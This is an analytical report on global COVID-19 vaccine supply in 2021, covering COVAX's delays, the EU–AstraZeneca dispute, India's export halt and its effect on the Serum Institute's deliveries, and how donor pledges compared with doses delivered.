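The real queue was less orderly, but one forecast from early 2021 followed the same pattern. *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) projected deliveries from the reported contracts, assuming capacity to vaccinate 3 billion people a year. High-income countries would reach 70 per cent coverage in 11.5 months, and the world as a whole in 23 months.

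### Why COVAX stood late in the queue

Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, said poorer countries received doses later because they ordered later. He said he had written to heads of state asking them to place orders, and that Pfizer had already allocated the doses by the time poorer countries did so. This account suits the company, but Agarwal and Reed found some support for it. They compared signing dates with first delivery dates in 367 contracts, adjusting for the vaccine and the buyer's income group. For each month that a country signed later, its first delivery came about 0.43 months later. Low-income countries signed five months after high-income ones on average, which would account for a delay of 2.2 months. A further 1.4 months of delay was unrelated to when they signed.

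On those figures, late signing accounts for 60 per cent of the delay. Agarwal and Reed prefer a second estimate, 75 per cent, which treats contracts signed in 2020 and 2021 separately. Among the 2020 contracts, the month of signing made no measurable difference to delivery, while in 2021 each month's delay in signing pushed delivery back by most of a month.

(The 75 per cent looks slightly too high. Agarwal and Reed put the 2021 effect at 0.82 months, but in their regression that number is the difference between the two years' effects. Adding the 2020 coefficient, which is slightly negative, gives 0.71 months and a share of 71 per cent. This doesn't change the argument.)

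These results are least reliable for the poorest countries. Low-income countries had signed only eight of the contracts, and half of those had led to no delivery, so the estimate for them in effect describes lower-middle-income countries. The data do not include COVAX's own contracts.

The order-date explanation fits some of COVAX's suppliers but not others. COVAX signed with the Serum Institute in August 2020 and with AstraZeneca that December, and the signing date made little difference among contracts from that year. India's export halt did far more damage to the Serum Institute order than its signing date did. Late signing better explains the cases of Pfizer, which signed with COVAX in January 2021, and of Moderna and Johnson & Johnson, which signed in May.

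Agarwal and Reed think a lack of cash might explain why COVAX signed late. They report that the COVAX AMC had 300 million dollars in June 2020 and 2 billion in December, though most of the December figure was still unpaid pledges. One year after it began, it had about 10 billion. Cooper and colleagues found that the shortage of cash led COVAX to sign non-binding memoranda with some firms, and only some of these memoranda became contracts. But some of the people they interviewed thought the contracts were delayed more by COVAX's caution about risk, the time it took to agree terms, and manufacturers' limited interest in dealing with it. COVAX had plenty of money by the time it signed with Moderna, but the company would supply only small volumes that year.

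Poor countries trying to buy vaccines for themselves were short of money. The World Bank and the Asian Development Bank would not lend for vaccines that had not yet been authorised, so governments couldn't use their loans for down payments on early orders. Some governments may also have held back because they expected free doses later.

The effect of COVAX's low prices is harder to assess. Agarwal and Reed adjust for vaccine type, which accounts for price differences between vaccines but not for rich and poor countries paying different prices for the same one. Some of the 1.4 months of delay unrelated to signing dates could therefore reflect price, but it could equally reflect export restrictions, which Agarwal and Reed suggest as a cause.

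There is still little proof that manufacturers deliberately put COVAX last. Some of the people Cooper and colleagues interviewed said that companies had not served customers in the order they signed, but outsiders cannot check this without the companies' order books. *Political Prioritization of Access to Medicines and Right to Health*, a commentary in a health policy journal, goes further, saying that companies deliberately delayed deliveries to COVAX. It also calls blaming advance purchase agreements for COVAX's failure "a highly stretched argument" and describes the secrecy of the contracts as the more pressing problem. That secrecy is also why the accusation of deliberate delay remains unproven.

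Rich countries' big contracts hurt COVAX by leaving it a small share of the early output. Axios exaggerated the effect in *The global vaccine failure*, which reported in June 2021 that American, European and British orders for 1.6 billion doses all had to be filled before COVAX could get any. This can't be literally true, because COVAX had been shipping doses since February and manufacturers were filling several orders at a time.

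Agarwal and Reed think earlier orders would probably have led companies to build more capacity. Vaccine prices held steady or fell during 2021 even as orders accelerated, which is some evidence for that view. Agarwal and Reed concede that rich countries could instead have responded by paying more, in which case the companies would have earned more and poor countries would have waited just as long.

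### The European Union goes to court

The penalties in some of COVAX's contracts applied only to an egregious failure to supply, so COVAX could do little about late deliveries. The European Union's dispute with AstraZeneca shows how much a stronger buyer could get by suing.

The EU signed for 300 million doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine in August 2020. In January 2021 the company announced that it would miss its delivery targets, and by the end of March it had delivered 30 million. Its chief executive, Pascal Soriot, said that Britain came first because it had signed three months earlier, and that the company had promised the EU only its "best effort", as The Journal reported. The EU's health commissioner, Stella Kyriakides, answered, "We reject the logic of first come, first served." In *Remarks by Commissioner Stella Kyriakides on vaccines*, she said that the EU had paid in advance so that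 the company would build capacity early, and that the contract contained no priority clause.

Soriot's dates are doubtful. According to The London Economic, contracts obtained by CNN showed that the EU signed one day before Britain and that both contracts used the same "best efforts" wording. Soriot may have been counting from an earlier, less formal British deal. If so, a buyer's place in the queue depended on which document the manufacturer chose to count.

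The European Commission sued AstraZeneca, asking for 90 million doses in the second quarter. On 18 June a Brussels court ordered the company to deliver 50 million by 27 September, with a penalty of 10 euros for each missing dose. The court found that AstraZeneca had reserved a British factory for Britain although the EU contract named that factory too, according to the European Commission's *Belgian Court orders AstraZeneca to deliver vaccine doses to the EU* (2021). Both sides described the ruling as a victory, and AstraZeneca stressed that the court had not given the EU priority over the company's other customers, Euronews (2021) reported.

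The order favoured AstraZeneca on quantity. The 50 million doses included everything delivered since the end of March, already more than 40 million, so the company had to supply fewer than 10 million more. In the September settlement, AstraZeneca promised the remaining 200 million doses by fixed dates up to March 2022, with capped rebates for lateness, according to the European Commission's *Daily News 03 / 09 / 2021* (2021). The same announcement reports that 70 per cent of the Union's adults were fully vaccinated, so even a rich buyer with good lawyers obtained firm dates only once it no longer badly needed the doses.

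COVAX would have found it hard to do even that well. Castillo and colleagues think manufacturers are unlikely to accept penalties close to the social cost of a delay. They also note that when output is fixed, a clause that speeds up delivery to one buyer delays delivery to another. Firm delivery dates for COVAX would therefore not have produced any more vaccine, but they would have been worth having because the buyers ahead of it were vaccinating people at much lower risk.

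### Insurance and new capacity

Rich countries' defenders can fairly reject the charge that ordering five doses a head was greedy, because in the summer of 2020 nobody knew which vaccines would work. Britain prudently spread its 340 million doses over six candidates, which the Tony Blair Institute's *Covid-19 Vaccine Realism* lists as those of AstraZeneca, Pfizer-BioNTech, Johnson & Johnson, Novavax, Sanofi-GSK and Valneva. That is an average of 57 million doses each. If only one had succeeded, an order of that size would have given two doses to about 28 million people, fewer than half of Britain's population. Only AstraZeneca and Pfizer-BioNTech supplied the British campaign in its opening months.

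The need for insurance justified placing the orders, but not keeping all of them after the trial results came in. Rich governments could have given up their place in the queue for the vaccines they no longer needed, which would have let manufacturers supply the next customer months sooner. Instead, the first donated doses did not reach COVAX until April 2021.

A more ambitious defence of the early contracts is that they created manufacturing capacity sooner. Manufacturers normally install large-scale production only after a vaccine has proved safe and effective. Castillo and colleagues say this delays mass vaccination by at least six months after approval. The early contracts let companies build during the trials instead. Castillo and colleagues put the resulting capacity at 3 billion courses a year and its value to the world at 17.4 trillion dollars, or more than 5,800 dollars per course,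 when buyers were paying between 6 and 40 dollars.

In their model, extra capacity most helps the people who would be vaccinated last. Raising it from 2 billion to 3 billion courses a year brings 70 per cent coverage forward by 5 months in high-income countries and by almost 11 months for the world as a whole. The economist Alex Tabarrok, one of the co-authors, wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021) that the early contracts were worth 2.4 trillion dollars if they made that difference. But nobody knows how much capacity companies would have built without the contracts, and the paper itself gives them only "some credit". Several of the co-authors had also advised governments or COVAX on these questions, so they were not neutral.

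Still, the basic claim is surely right. In the example of the three invented countries, suppose A's early money doubles the factory's output to 8 million doses a month. If the factory fills orders by date, C reaches 20 per cent in mid-May instead of at the end of September. C is much better off than it would have been without A's money, but still worse off than if the original, smaller factory had split its output by population. C does best if the larger factory brings every country to 20 per cent before it returns to filling orders by date. C then gets there in mid-February, and A finishes its campaign in mid-March, exactly when it would have finished if the smaller factory had served it first.

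A government could therefore, at least on paper, pay for capacity without taking the first doses. Governments might reply that their voters would never have let them risk billions without a place at the front of the queue. That may be true, but it is a political constraint, and voters might still have accepted less priority than rich countries took.

The defence also weakens with time. *Expert Views on COVAX and Equitable Global Access to COVID-19 Vaccines*, written while COVAX was making its first deliveries, accepts that bilateral deals could benefit everyone while they were paying for development and new production. But by then manufacturing had run into bottlenecks, so more doses for one country meant fewer for another. Castillo and colleagues would have had governments contract for production capacity instead of a number of doses. A contract for doses lets the manufacturer save money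 by building a small factory and delivering slowly, whereas a contract for capacity pays for the factory itself. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, likewise recommend that buyers fund capacity directly and bear most of the risk of failure.

### Bottled in South Africa, shipped to Europe

In August 2021 it emerged that a factory in Gqeberha, South Africa, was sending Johnson & Johnson vaccine to Europe. The factory, owned by the South African firm Aspen Pharmacare, received the active ingredient from elsewhere and bottled the vaccine. Fewer than 3 per cent of Africans were fully vaccinated at the time. Tedros, WHO's director-general, said he was "stunned".

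Reports differ on the number of doses. IOL's *J&J vaccines produced in SA are being exported to Europe* repeats a New York Times figure of 32 million. CHEManager's *Europe to Return J&J Covid Shots to Africa* (2021) gives about 20 million, citing the Wall Street Journal. Devex's *Europe receiving 10M COVID-19 vaccine doses produced in South Africa* gives 10 million for August and September alone, citing the former British prime minister Gordon Brown. By 19 August, Johnson & Johnson had delivered only 21.5 million doses to the EU from all its factories. The 32 million figure can be right only if many of the South African doses were still in warehouses, as some certainly were.

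If orders should be filled in the sequence they were signed, Johnson & Johnson had a case for using Aspen's plant in South Africa to supply the European Union. The EU had signed with the company in October 2020, four months before South Africa did. It was due 55 million doses by the end of June 2021 but had received well under half of them, because a contractor's factory in the United States had contaminated the vaccine. The European Commission explained that Aspen was filling the gap temporarily, according to DispatchLIVE's *EU says deal to use Aspen plant in South Africa to bottle vaccines is temporary* (2021). On that reasoning, the company was using a spare bottling line to catch up on an earlier order, and it didn't matter which country the line was in.

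The EU's own figures undercut that argument. Its members had used only 60 per cent of the Johnson & Johnson doses they already had, and many had stopped using the vaccine over health concerns. That left about 8.6 million doses unused in Europe while more arrived from Africa, where vaccination had hardly begun. The EU had gone from crowding out other buyers to something close to hoarding. The European regulator had not approved the Aspen factory, so the EU could re-export the doses made there but not use them.

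South Africa could not keep the doses because its contract with Johnson & Johnson required it to waive its right to restrict vaccine exports. The health department said it was unhappy with the condition but had accepted it. Governments with more bargaining power kept that right, and some used it.

Political pressure changed the arrangement within three weeks. On 2 September Strive Masiyiwa, the African Union's vaccine envoy, announced that the exports had stopped and that doses still in European warehouses would come back. Aspen would now produce under licence for Africa, according to The Gleaner's *Vaccines made in South Africa to stay in Africa, says envoy* (2021).

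The main beneficiary was the African Vaccine Acquisition Trust, which Masiyiwa coordinated. The African Export-Import Bank had given it credit, and member states could pay for their doses with World Bank loans. It had ordered 400 million doses from Johnson & Johnson, half of what the continent needed to vaccinate 60 per cent of its people. Part of that order was probably an option, since Johnson & Johnson said its agreements with the trust and COVAX totalled 420 million doses. Delivery was slow. The trust shipped 6.4 million doses in August and hoped to ship 20 million in September. Even at that rate, delivering 400 million would have taken 20 months.

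In a 2023 statement defending its South African contract, Johnson & Johnson said that more than 85 per cent of its doses had gone to low- and middle-income countries. That total does not show which countries got doses first, because it covers the years of surplus as well as the months of shortage. The company also mentions hundreds of millions of doses donated by richer governments. South Africa had ordered 31 million doses by April 2021 and got its first shipments in June. After receiving 19.6 million, it tried to cancel the rest because too few people still wanted them, Devex reported in *J&J delays could leave South Africa paying for COVID-19 vaccine doses*.

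## Export halts: India's 2021 stop and the loss of COVAX's main supplier

South Africa had signed away its right to restrict vaccine exports, but India, the European Union and the United States had kept theirs. All three held back vaccines or ingredients in early 2021. India's halt hurt COVAX most, because COVAX had planned to get most of its early doses from one Indian company.

### Ways of keeping vaccine at home

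An export halt occurs when a government stops vaccine shipments abroad. The clearest kind is a published ban, which states what may not leave the country, from what date and with what exceptions, so foreign buyers can plan around it.

Under an authorisation rule, exporters need a permit for each shipment, which the government can refuse. The European Union introduced such a rule at the end of January 2021, with an exemption for COVAX's deliveries to poorer economies. In March, Italy used it to block 250,000 doses bound for Australia. *India’s record wave of COVID-19 infections threatens the global vaccine supply* (McGregor, 2021) reports that the EU tightened the rule later that month and that Australia accused it of banning exports. Most shipments still went ahead. The EU was by then exporting more doses than its own members were receiving, according to Bloomberg figures cited in Panjiva's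 *Serum Institute pleads for COVID-19 supplies as U.S. slashes API shipments*.

The United States claimed priority on vaccine ingredients and equipment under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require companies to fill its orders first. Such orders don't forbid exports, but a foreign factory that needs the same supplies may have to wait a long time for them. Matters India (2021) reported that Adar Poonawalla, chief executive of the Serum Institute of India, called the result an "embargo" and asked President Biden on 16 April 2021 to lift it. His company imported filters, bags and growth media from American suppliers. A month earlier, in Press Trust of India's *US export curbs can limit COVID-19 vaccine production, availability* (2021), he had warned that manufacturers could not replace such materials within six months or even a year.

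The United States was also keeping its finished vaccine. In late March, Axios' *India pauses vaccine exports amid surge in cases* (2021) reported that the United States was exporting no doses. Contracts from the Trump administration barred the four main suppliers from donating their surplus abroad, according to a Vanity Fair report that McGregor cites.

Poonawalla's complaint about ingredients was mainly about the Novavax vaccine, which Serum was preparing to make. A shortage of American filters may have slowed that work, but it can't explain why finished doses of Covishield, Serum's version of the AstraZeneca vaccine, stayed in India.

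### COVAX's bet on one company

Serum is the world's largest vaccine maker by number of doses, and Gavi had bought from it for years. In June 2020 Serum announced a licence to make AstraZeneca's vaccine, and AstraZeneca taught it how. Gavi then ordered 100 million doses that summer and another 100 million in September, at 3 dollars a dose. Each order was for whichever of Serum's two vaccines came first. Gavi paid half in advance, 300 million dollars in all, with money the Gates Foundation provided before anyone knew whether either vaccine would work. Cooper and colleagues report an understanding that Serum would spend the advance on extra capacity to supply the COVAX AMC's 92 economies.

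Sources disagree about how much COVAX had on order when exports stopped. Associated Press (2021) reports 200 million doses under contract and 350 million in unfinished agreements. Cooper and colleagues report 240 million doses of Covishield and 300 million of the Novavax vaccine, plus options on hundreds of millions more. The totals, 550 and 540 million, are close enough that they probably cover much the same orders, divided differently into firm and provisional. The 1.1 billion in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How Covax failed on its promise to vaccinate the world* (2021) presumably includes the options. Cooper and colleagues' breakdown is the most useful of the three because it separates the vaccine Serum could already ship from the one regulators had yet to approve.

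More than 110 million doses were due before May 2021. In COVAX's first three allocation rounds, which covered January to May, Serum was to supply 64 per cent of the doses, AstraZeneca 30 per cent and Pfizer 6 per cent. Serum and AstraZeneca made the same vaccine, so it accounted for 94 per cent of the planned early supply.

The Novavax order gave COVAX some protection against the failure of one vaccine, but not against a factory fire or a change of government policy, because both vaccines would come from the same company in the same country.

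Serum was behind schedule before the halt. Poonawalla had promised 400 million doses by the end of 2020, but a month into 2021 the company had made only 70 million, according to Bloomberg's *Problems at Biggest Vaccine Maker Leave World Short on Covid Shots* (2021). He blamed uncertainty about the Indian licence and a lack of storage space. In January a fire destroyed equipment and delayed new production lines. Some of COVAX's doses would probably have been late even if India had not stopped exports.

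### A halt without a published order

On 3 January 2021 Poonawalla said that India would not allow exports of the vaccine for several months, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Why India is banning the export of newly approved vaccines* reported. Two days later he announced that Serum could export to every country (Scroll.in's *Export of Covishield allowed to all countries, says Serum CEO Adar Poonawalla* (2021)). On 21 February he asked foreign governments to be patient because Serum had "been directed" to put India's needs first, but he didn't say by whom. COVAX's first international shipment, of Serum's vaccine, landed in Ghana three days later.

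By 2 April, India had sent 64.4 million doses to more than 80 countries under a programme called Vaccine Maitri, or "vaccine friendship". It sold 35.7 million of these commercially, supplied 18.2 million through COVAX and gave away 10.4 million, according to foreign ministry figures reported by The Hindu. About a week later, the data site Think Global Health counted 27.5 million doses donated by all countries combined. If the two counts are comparable, India had given more than a third of them.

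Then the second wave arrived. On 6 April India confirmed 115,736 new cases, ten times its daily average in January and February. By then it had given 84 million doses, enough to fully vaccinate 3 per cent of its people.

Gavi's *COVAX updates participants on delivery delays for vaccines from Serum Institute* (2021), published on 25 March, warned of delays in March and April. COVAX had received 28 million doses from Serum and expected 40 million more in March and up to 50 million in April. Axios reported the same day that India had exported no vaccines for a week.

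A foreign ministry spokesman denied on 2 April that India had banned vaccine exports, and the High Commission of India in Colombo repeated the denial two days later (*Response of spokesperson of the Indian High Commission to media queries*, 2021). A commentary in The Wire points out that no formal order was ever made public. Poonawalla said in April that Serum had "chosen to prioritize India temporarily". In August his father Cyrus, the company's chairman, called the government's ban a "very bad move" and said his son had asked him not to discuss it (NDTV, *Vaccine Export Ban "Very Bad" Move*, 2021).

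The father's account is more believable. Serum had customers in about 150 countries, many of whom had paid in advance, and little commercial reason to abandon them all at once. *Serum Institute of India resumes COVAX shipments of COVID-19 vaccines* (Jerving, 2021) reports that when exports resumed, the company attributed this to a government decision. The denials were accurate only in the sense that nobody had published a ban, since India evidently halted exports by withholding permission.

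This also explains why sources give different dates for the start of the halt. Associated Press says March and Bloomberg says April, while Cooper and colleagues say April in their findings and March in their conclusions. According to the ministry's list, as summarised in The Wire, the last commercial shipment left on 29 March, the last one for COVAX on 16 April and the last gift on 22 April. Large deliveries to COVAX therefore stopped in March, as Gavi's notice indicates, and small ones in April. Gifts continued for more than three weeks after sales ended, which suggests that officials decided case by case.

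India halted exports without issuing an order, so the halt had no set end date. In April Poonawalla expected it to last until at least June, but by June the Serum Institute was talking about the end of the year. Foreign health ministries had only these estimates to use in planning second doses.

Serum, COVAX's main supplier, had delivered just under 30 million doses to the programme when the halt began. Some had stayed in India, which was one of the 92 funded economies and had received 10 million COVAX doses in January. Subtracting those from the 28 million in Gavi's notice leaves 18 million, almost exactly what the foreign ministry said India had sent abroad through COVAX. So other countries had probably received fewer than 20 million Serum doses through COVAX.

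### Countries left waiting

COVAX's deliveries nearly stopped. Over two weeks around the start of April, fewer than 2 million doses were ready to ship to the 92 funded economies, according to Associated Press' *Stalled at first jab*. Gavi said the delays affected 60 countries. In June, Bruce Aylward, a senior adviser at WHO, estimated that 30 or 40 countries could not give second doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine on schedule (WHO's *COVID-19 Virtual Press conference transcript* (2021)).

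Bangladesh shows how this happened. It had ordered 30 million doses directly from Serum, and by late April it had received 10.2 million, of which 3.2 million were gifts from India, according to The Financial Express. Figures in The Business Standard's *Bangladesh halts administering first shot of Covid vaccine* show how many people were stranded:

| Bangladesh, about 25 April 2021 | Million |
|---|---|
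| People with a first dose | 5.82 |
| People with a second dose | 2.33 |
| People waiting for a second dose | 3.49 |
| Doses in stock | 2.05 |
| People for whom there was no second dose | 1.44 |

Bangladesh's government stopped giving first doses on 26 April to save the remaining vaccine for second doses. It later suspended the whole campaign, which resumed for front-line workers when a small supply of Sinopharm vaccine arrived from China. COVAX could offer little in the meantime. *National COVID-19 Response of the Government of Bangladesh* (United Nations in Bangladesh, 2021) lists 100,620 Pfizer doses, due by the end of June, for a country of more than 160 million people.

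Nepal, with 28 million people, had ordered 2 million doses from Serum and received half. It had also expected 13 million from COVAX but had received about 380,000 by June. Both countries had their own contracts with Serum, but these were no safer than COVAX's because India's government controlled the exports under both.

One dose still gives some immunity, though less than two, as Duncan Nyukuri, a doctor in Nairobi, told patients worried about a late second dose. The export halt probably did the most harm to people who were still unvaccinated when first doses stopped.

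The interruption also did lasting damage to vaccination campaigns. Namibians travelled long distances to clinics that had no vaccine, and the country's top health official, Ben Nangombe, said of them, "They won't come back." In Nigeria, the official in charge of vaccination blamed the delay for the spread of conspiracy theories. Kate O'Brien, a vaccine specialist at WHO, said even rich countries with a reliable supply had needed three or four months to get vaccination up to full speed. A country that stopped in April might have to build up much of its pace again when doses returned.

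Cooper and colleagues report that COVAX looked for other suppliers, but part of its money was committed to firm orders that Serum was not filling, so Gavi had to raise more for new contracts. Non-Indian vaccines averaged about 4.50 to 6 dollars a dose, 50 to 100 per cent more than Serum's, according to an internal report obtained by The Bureau of Investigative Journalism. COVAX signed with six more companies between May and July, but some had no WHO approval yet and others delivered slowly.

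### Who used the new capacity

Serum kept producing, and by October 2021 it had supplied an estimated 867 million doses to India's vaccination programme. COVAX had committed 180 million doses to India. Donors had helped pay for Serum's capacity on behalf of 92 economies, including India, but it mostly served India.

COVAX lost its turn on Serum's production lines, but India did not seize vaccine that COVAX had bought. The Indian government paid for its own doses, and according to a note in the evaluation by Cooper and colleagues, COVAX-funded doses did not go to Indians during the halt. Cyrus Poonawalla said that Serum had offered to return the advance payments, and hinted that the Gates Foundation and WHO had declined because they hoped exports would soon resume.

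The money still helped poor people. India is a lower-middle-income country with roughly a third of the population of the funded economies. When the Serum Institute of India (2020) announced the first order, it described the doses as "for India and low- and middle-income Countries". An old man in Bihar had as good a claim to a dose as an old man in Kenya. The fair complaint is that for eight months India got nearly all the doses and the other 91 economies got almost none.

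Gavi's share of the credit for India's vaccination is unclear. Serum had been investing in COVID-19 vaccines at its own risk since March 2020, and nobody has published how much of the new capacity the 300 million dollars paid for.

### Emergency and after

India had a good case for keeping most of its vaccine in April. Serum expected to make about 60 million doses of Covishield a month. Sending COVAX the full 50 million planned for April would have left only 10 million for 1.4 billion Indians at the start of a catastrophic outbreak, and it is hard to imagine any government accepting that. Axios noted that India had also exported 65 per cent of its output up to mid-March, at a time when the United States was exporting none. Adar Poonawalla compared his country's priorities with those of America and Europe, and McGregor thinks the comparison had some merit.

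The halt was much harder to justify in the months that followed. According to public counts, daily cases in India peaked at about 400,000 in early May and had fallen to about 50,000 by the end of June, but the halt continued for another five months. Fortune (2021) reported that 41 per cent of Indians had received at least one dose by mid-September. In early October, 98 per cent of people in low-income countries were still unvaccinated.

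India's government could reply that only 13 per cent of its people were fully vaccinated in September, that another wave might come, and that richer countries were already planning boosters. These are reasons to keep most of the doses, but they don't justify keeping practically all of them. If India had exported a fifth of Serum's April output, 12 million doses a month, and kept the other 48 million, it would have exported 96 million doses over eight months, more than three times what COVAX had received from Serum before the halt. As production grew, 12 million doses a month would have become a smaller share of output.

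Exports to COVAX resumed on 26 November 2021, with a first consignment for Tajikistan. The Serum Institute of India (2021) linked this to passing a billion doses of Covishield ahead of schedule. It expected shipments to grow substantially in the first quarter of 2022, by which time COVAX had more vaccine than countries wanted. Most of Serum's doses therefore did not reach COVAX while vaccine was scarce, however many arrived later.

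Whether this broke a promise depends on who had made one. Serum had contracts and did not fulfil them on time, and AstraZeneca sent it a legal notice, which reporters raised with the foreign ministry in India News Network's *‘No ban on exports of vaccines’*. But Serum could not export without permission. The Indian government had not signed the contracts, and in its notice Gavi describes Serum's deliveries to COVAX as running "alongside its commitments to the Government of India". McGregor writes that India had promised hundreds of millions of doses to poorer countries in 2021. If so, India broke a political promise that COVAX could not enforce.

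### What COVAX could have done

COVAX had plenty of warning before the halt. A confidential UNICEF briefing in the summer of 2020 noted that the scheme might depend too heavily on Indian manufacturing, and UNICEF had already struggled to get protective equipment out of India. Poonawalla's statements in January and February were further warnings. Taylor (2021), in *Will India’s export controls doom supply for low- and middle-income countries*, wrote in the week of Gavi's notice that the halt probably shouldn't have surprised anyone. Doctors Without Borders' *COVAX* lists the reliance on Serum among Gavi's questionable decisions and blames it partly on a reluctance to take outside advice.

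COVAX says it had no alternative to Serum because rich countries had already reserved the other manufacturers' capacity. Seth Berkley, Gavi's chief executive, also cited Serum's scale, low price and early WHO approval. Cooper and colleagues call the choice reasonable at the time and doubt that any other supplier could have matched Serum's volumes in the first half of 2021.

This is a good reason to have bought from Serum, but not to have left the Indian government out of the arrangement. People involved in the deal told Cooper and colleagues that COVAX had not approached the government about export controls before the halt, despite UNICEF's warnings. A Gavi committee had also held a special session on India in late 2020 and stressed the need to work with its government.

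In return for the 300 million dollars, COVAX could have asked India for a written commitment to allow exports of a minimum share of each month's output. India might have refused, or might have suspended the commitment in April. But as the wave receded in July, COVAX would at least have had an agreed figure to hold the government to.

COVAX could also have passed the warning on to health ministries. When the first doses arrived, the ministries had to decide whether to use them all at once and trust that more would come, or keep half for second injections. They made that choice without knowing about the risk UNICEF had described the summer before.

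## Donated doses: pledges scored against deliveries

When most of Serum's vaccine stayed in India, COVAX turned to governments that had ordered more doses than their own people could use. Cooper and colleagues report that COVAX's designers had left donations out of the plan partly because they were frustrated with the swine flu response, which had relied on donations. Governments promised far more doses than they delivered in 2021, but the size of the shortfall depends on which doses count as promised and which as given.

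### From announcement to injection

A donor first announces a donation, often at a summit. The donation becomes a firm commitment when the donor agrees terms with the manufacturer and with COVAX or the receiving country. The doses then ship, the recipient's health ministry receives them, and nurses inject them, but the number of doses can fall at every stage from announcement to injection.

By the end of 2021, governments had pledged about 1.3 billion doses. COVAX counted more than 900 million as donated, and 470 million had arrived. Donors had therefore delivered about 36 per cent of the doses they had pledged, or about 52 per cent of those COVAX counted as donated. The first figure is rough because some of the pledged doses may have been meant for direct gifts outside COVAX. Many governments cited donations that COVAX had accepted as evidence that they had kept their promises, according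 to *COVAX, vaccine donations and the politics of global vaccine inequity*, although those doses could take months to arrive.

Even the number of donated doses delivered is uncertain. The same study counts 543 million out of the 910 million doses that COVAX delivered in 2021, or 60 per cent. Cooper and colleagues give 470 million out of 957 million, or 49 per cent. COVAX's own statistics added to the uncertainty. The University of Oslo's *ACT Today for future vaccine sharing* criticises them for switching between "pledged", "secured", "ordered" and "delivered" doses and for rarely covering injections.

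Counting injections would give a much lower score. By mid-June 2022 COVAX had shipped more than 1.5 billion doses, including over 670 million donated ones, but only 13 per cent of people in low-income countries were fully vaccinated, according to UNICEF UK's *Path to Progress* (2022). That percentage reflects the state of recipients' clinics as well as donors' conduct. It is therefore fairer to score donors on the doses that countries receive, provided they arrive with enough time left to use them.

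### What the G7 promised at Carbis Bay

The best-known pledge came from the G7, a group of rich democracies made up of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, with the European Union also taking part. The leaders met at Carbis Bay in Cornwall in June 2021, and Nardelli (2021) reported in *G7 leaders pledge to deliver 1 billion vaccine doses globally* a promise of at least a billion extra doses over the next year.

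The leaders' own statement was more careful. In it the G7 (2021) undertook "to share at least 870 million doses directly over the next year" and aimed to deliver at least half by the end of 2021. The billion covered everything the members had committed since their previous meeting, in February. Larger totals were in circulation too:

| Total | What it covered |
|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | Angela Merkel's figure, which included earlier contributions and future exports |
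| Over 2 billion | Doses to be shared directly, plus the doses that all the G7's money for COVAX could buy |
| 1 billion | Commitments since February 2021 |
| 870 million | Doses to be shared directly over the next year |
| 613 million | Doses that were new at the summit |

The last figure, 613 million doses, comes from a Bloomberg report in Gulf News. It is the sum of an American pledge of 500 million, a British pledge of 100 million and a Canadian pledge of 13 million. Taylor, in *The G7 underwhelms, with numbers that don’t add up*, added 5 million from France and 30 million from Japan and got 648 million. Another version of the Bloomberg story, at BNN Bloomberg, gives a total of as many as 700 million.

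Taylor could not work out how the G7 had reached 870 million and wondered whether the total included money converted into doses. The ONE Campaign, an anti-poverty group, says it did. Canada counted money as doses at home, describing its contribution as up to 100 million doses, although all but 13 million of them represented money it had already promised to COVAX.

Even so, most of the 870 million doses were probably real. Taylor's 648 million, plus the 100 million that the European Union had already offered for 2021 and the 80 million that President Biden had promised to share by the end of June, comes to 828 million, which leaves only 42 million to explain. But this is a guess at how the G7 reached its total, and Taylor's complaint stands because without a list of who owed what, nobody could hold the leaders to that total.

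The 500 million doses from the United States were not all additional, because it redirected 2 billion dollars that it had promised to COVAX to help fund them. COVAX was paying an estimated 6.75 dollars for a dose of Pfizer's vaccine, so the same money would have bought it almost 300 million doses. COVAX was a weaker customer than the American government and might have waited much longer for them, so the switch may well have been good for the recipients.

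### One year later

In June 2022 Oxfam compared the donors' pledges with the deliveries Airfinity had recorded up to 9 June. The European figures are for "Team Europe", which consists of the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

| Donor | Pledged (million doses) | Delivered (million doses) | Share | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,200 | 550.7 | 46% | End of 2022 |
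| Team Europe | 700 | 395.1 | 56% | Mid-2022 |
| Britain | 100 | 39.1 | 39% | June 2022 |
| Japan | 60 | 38.5 | 64% | Not stated |
| Canada | 50.7 | 15.4 | 30% | End of 2022 |
| All | 2,110.7 | 1,038.8 | 49% | |

Oxfam presents the 49 per cent as a broken promise, which is partly unfair because the American and Canadian pledges still had more than six months to run. Britain and Team Europe are easier to judge because their deadlines were only weeks away. Together they had delivered 54 per cent.

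The table also counts pledges made after Carbis Bay, so a government could lower its score by promising more. The United States would have scored 95 per cent for its deliveries if it had pledged only the 580 million doses it had offered by the time of the summit.

Measured against the narrower promise of 870 million, the same deliveries look like a success. The total of 1,038.8 million is 119 per cent of it. However, that total includes gifts from European countries outside the G7, such as Spain and Norway. Counting only France, Germany and Italy from Team Europe brings the deliveries down to 884 million, or 102 per cent. (Removing the other Europeans makes no difference to Oxfam's own score, since it lowers pledges and deliveries alike. The seven countries had pledged 1,806 million doses and delivered 49 per cent.)

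Airfinity's count exceeds 870 million by only 14 million doses and may include some that arrived before the summit. Still, the G7 more or less met the commitment in its statement, though it fell short of the billion doses reported in headlines.

At its next summit, in late June, the G7 (2022) announced that it had exceeded its commitment and "made available" more than 1.175 billion doses. That is well above the number Airfinity had recorded as delivered three weeks earlier, even including doses from the rest of Team Europe. The most likely explanation is that the G7 counted doses its members had offered but not yet sent.

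The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars and students at the University of Toronto, grades how well G7 members keep their summit promises. In March 2022 it gave the vaccine pledge 88 per cent, with only partial marks for Britain and Italy (Kieffer and Regimbal 2022, *2021 G7 Cornwall Summit Interim Compliance Report*). In June it raised the grade to 100 per cent, with full marks for all seven countries and the European Union (Kieffer and Regimbal 2022, *2021 G7 Cornwall Summit Final Compliance Report*).

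Britain got full marks with 39 per cent of its pledge delivered because, under the group's rules, the number of doses did not affect the grade as long as a country gave as many as it could. A member earned the top score if it had taken steps to speed up deliveries and had "made efforts to share doses". Funding COVAX and sending health workers abroad both counted towards speeding up deliveries. The grades therefore show that every member did something, but they don't measure the percentage of doses delivered.

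So the following scores all describe roughly the same year of giving:

| What was given | What was promised | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Doses delivered by the seven G7 countries | Everything those countries had pledged | 49% |
| The same | 1 billion | 88% |
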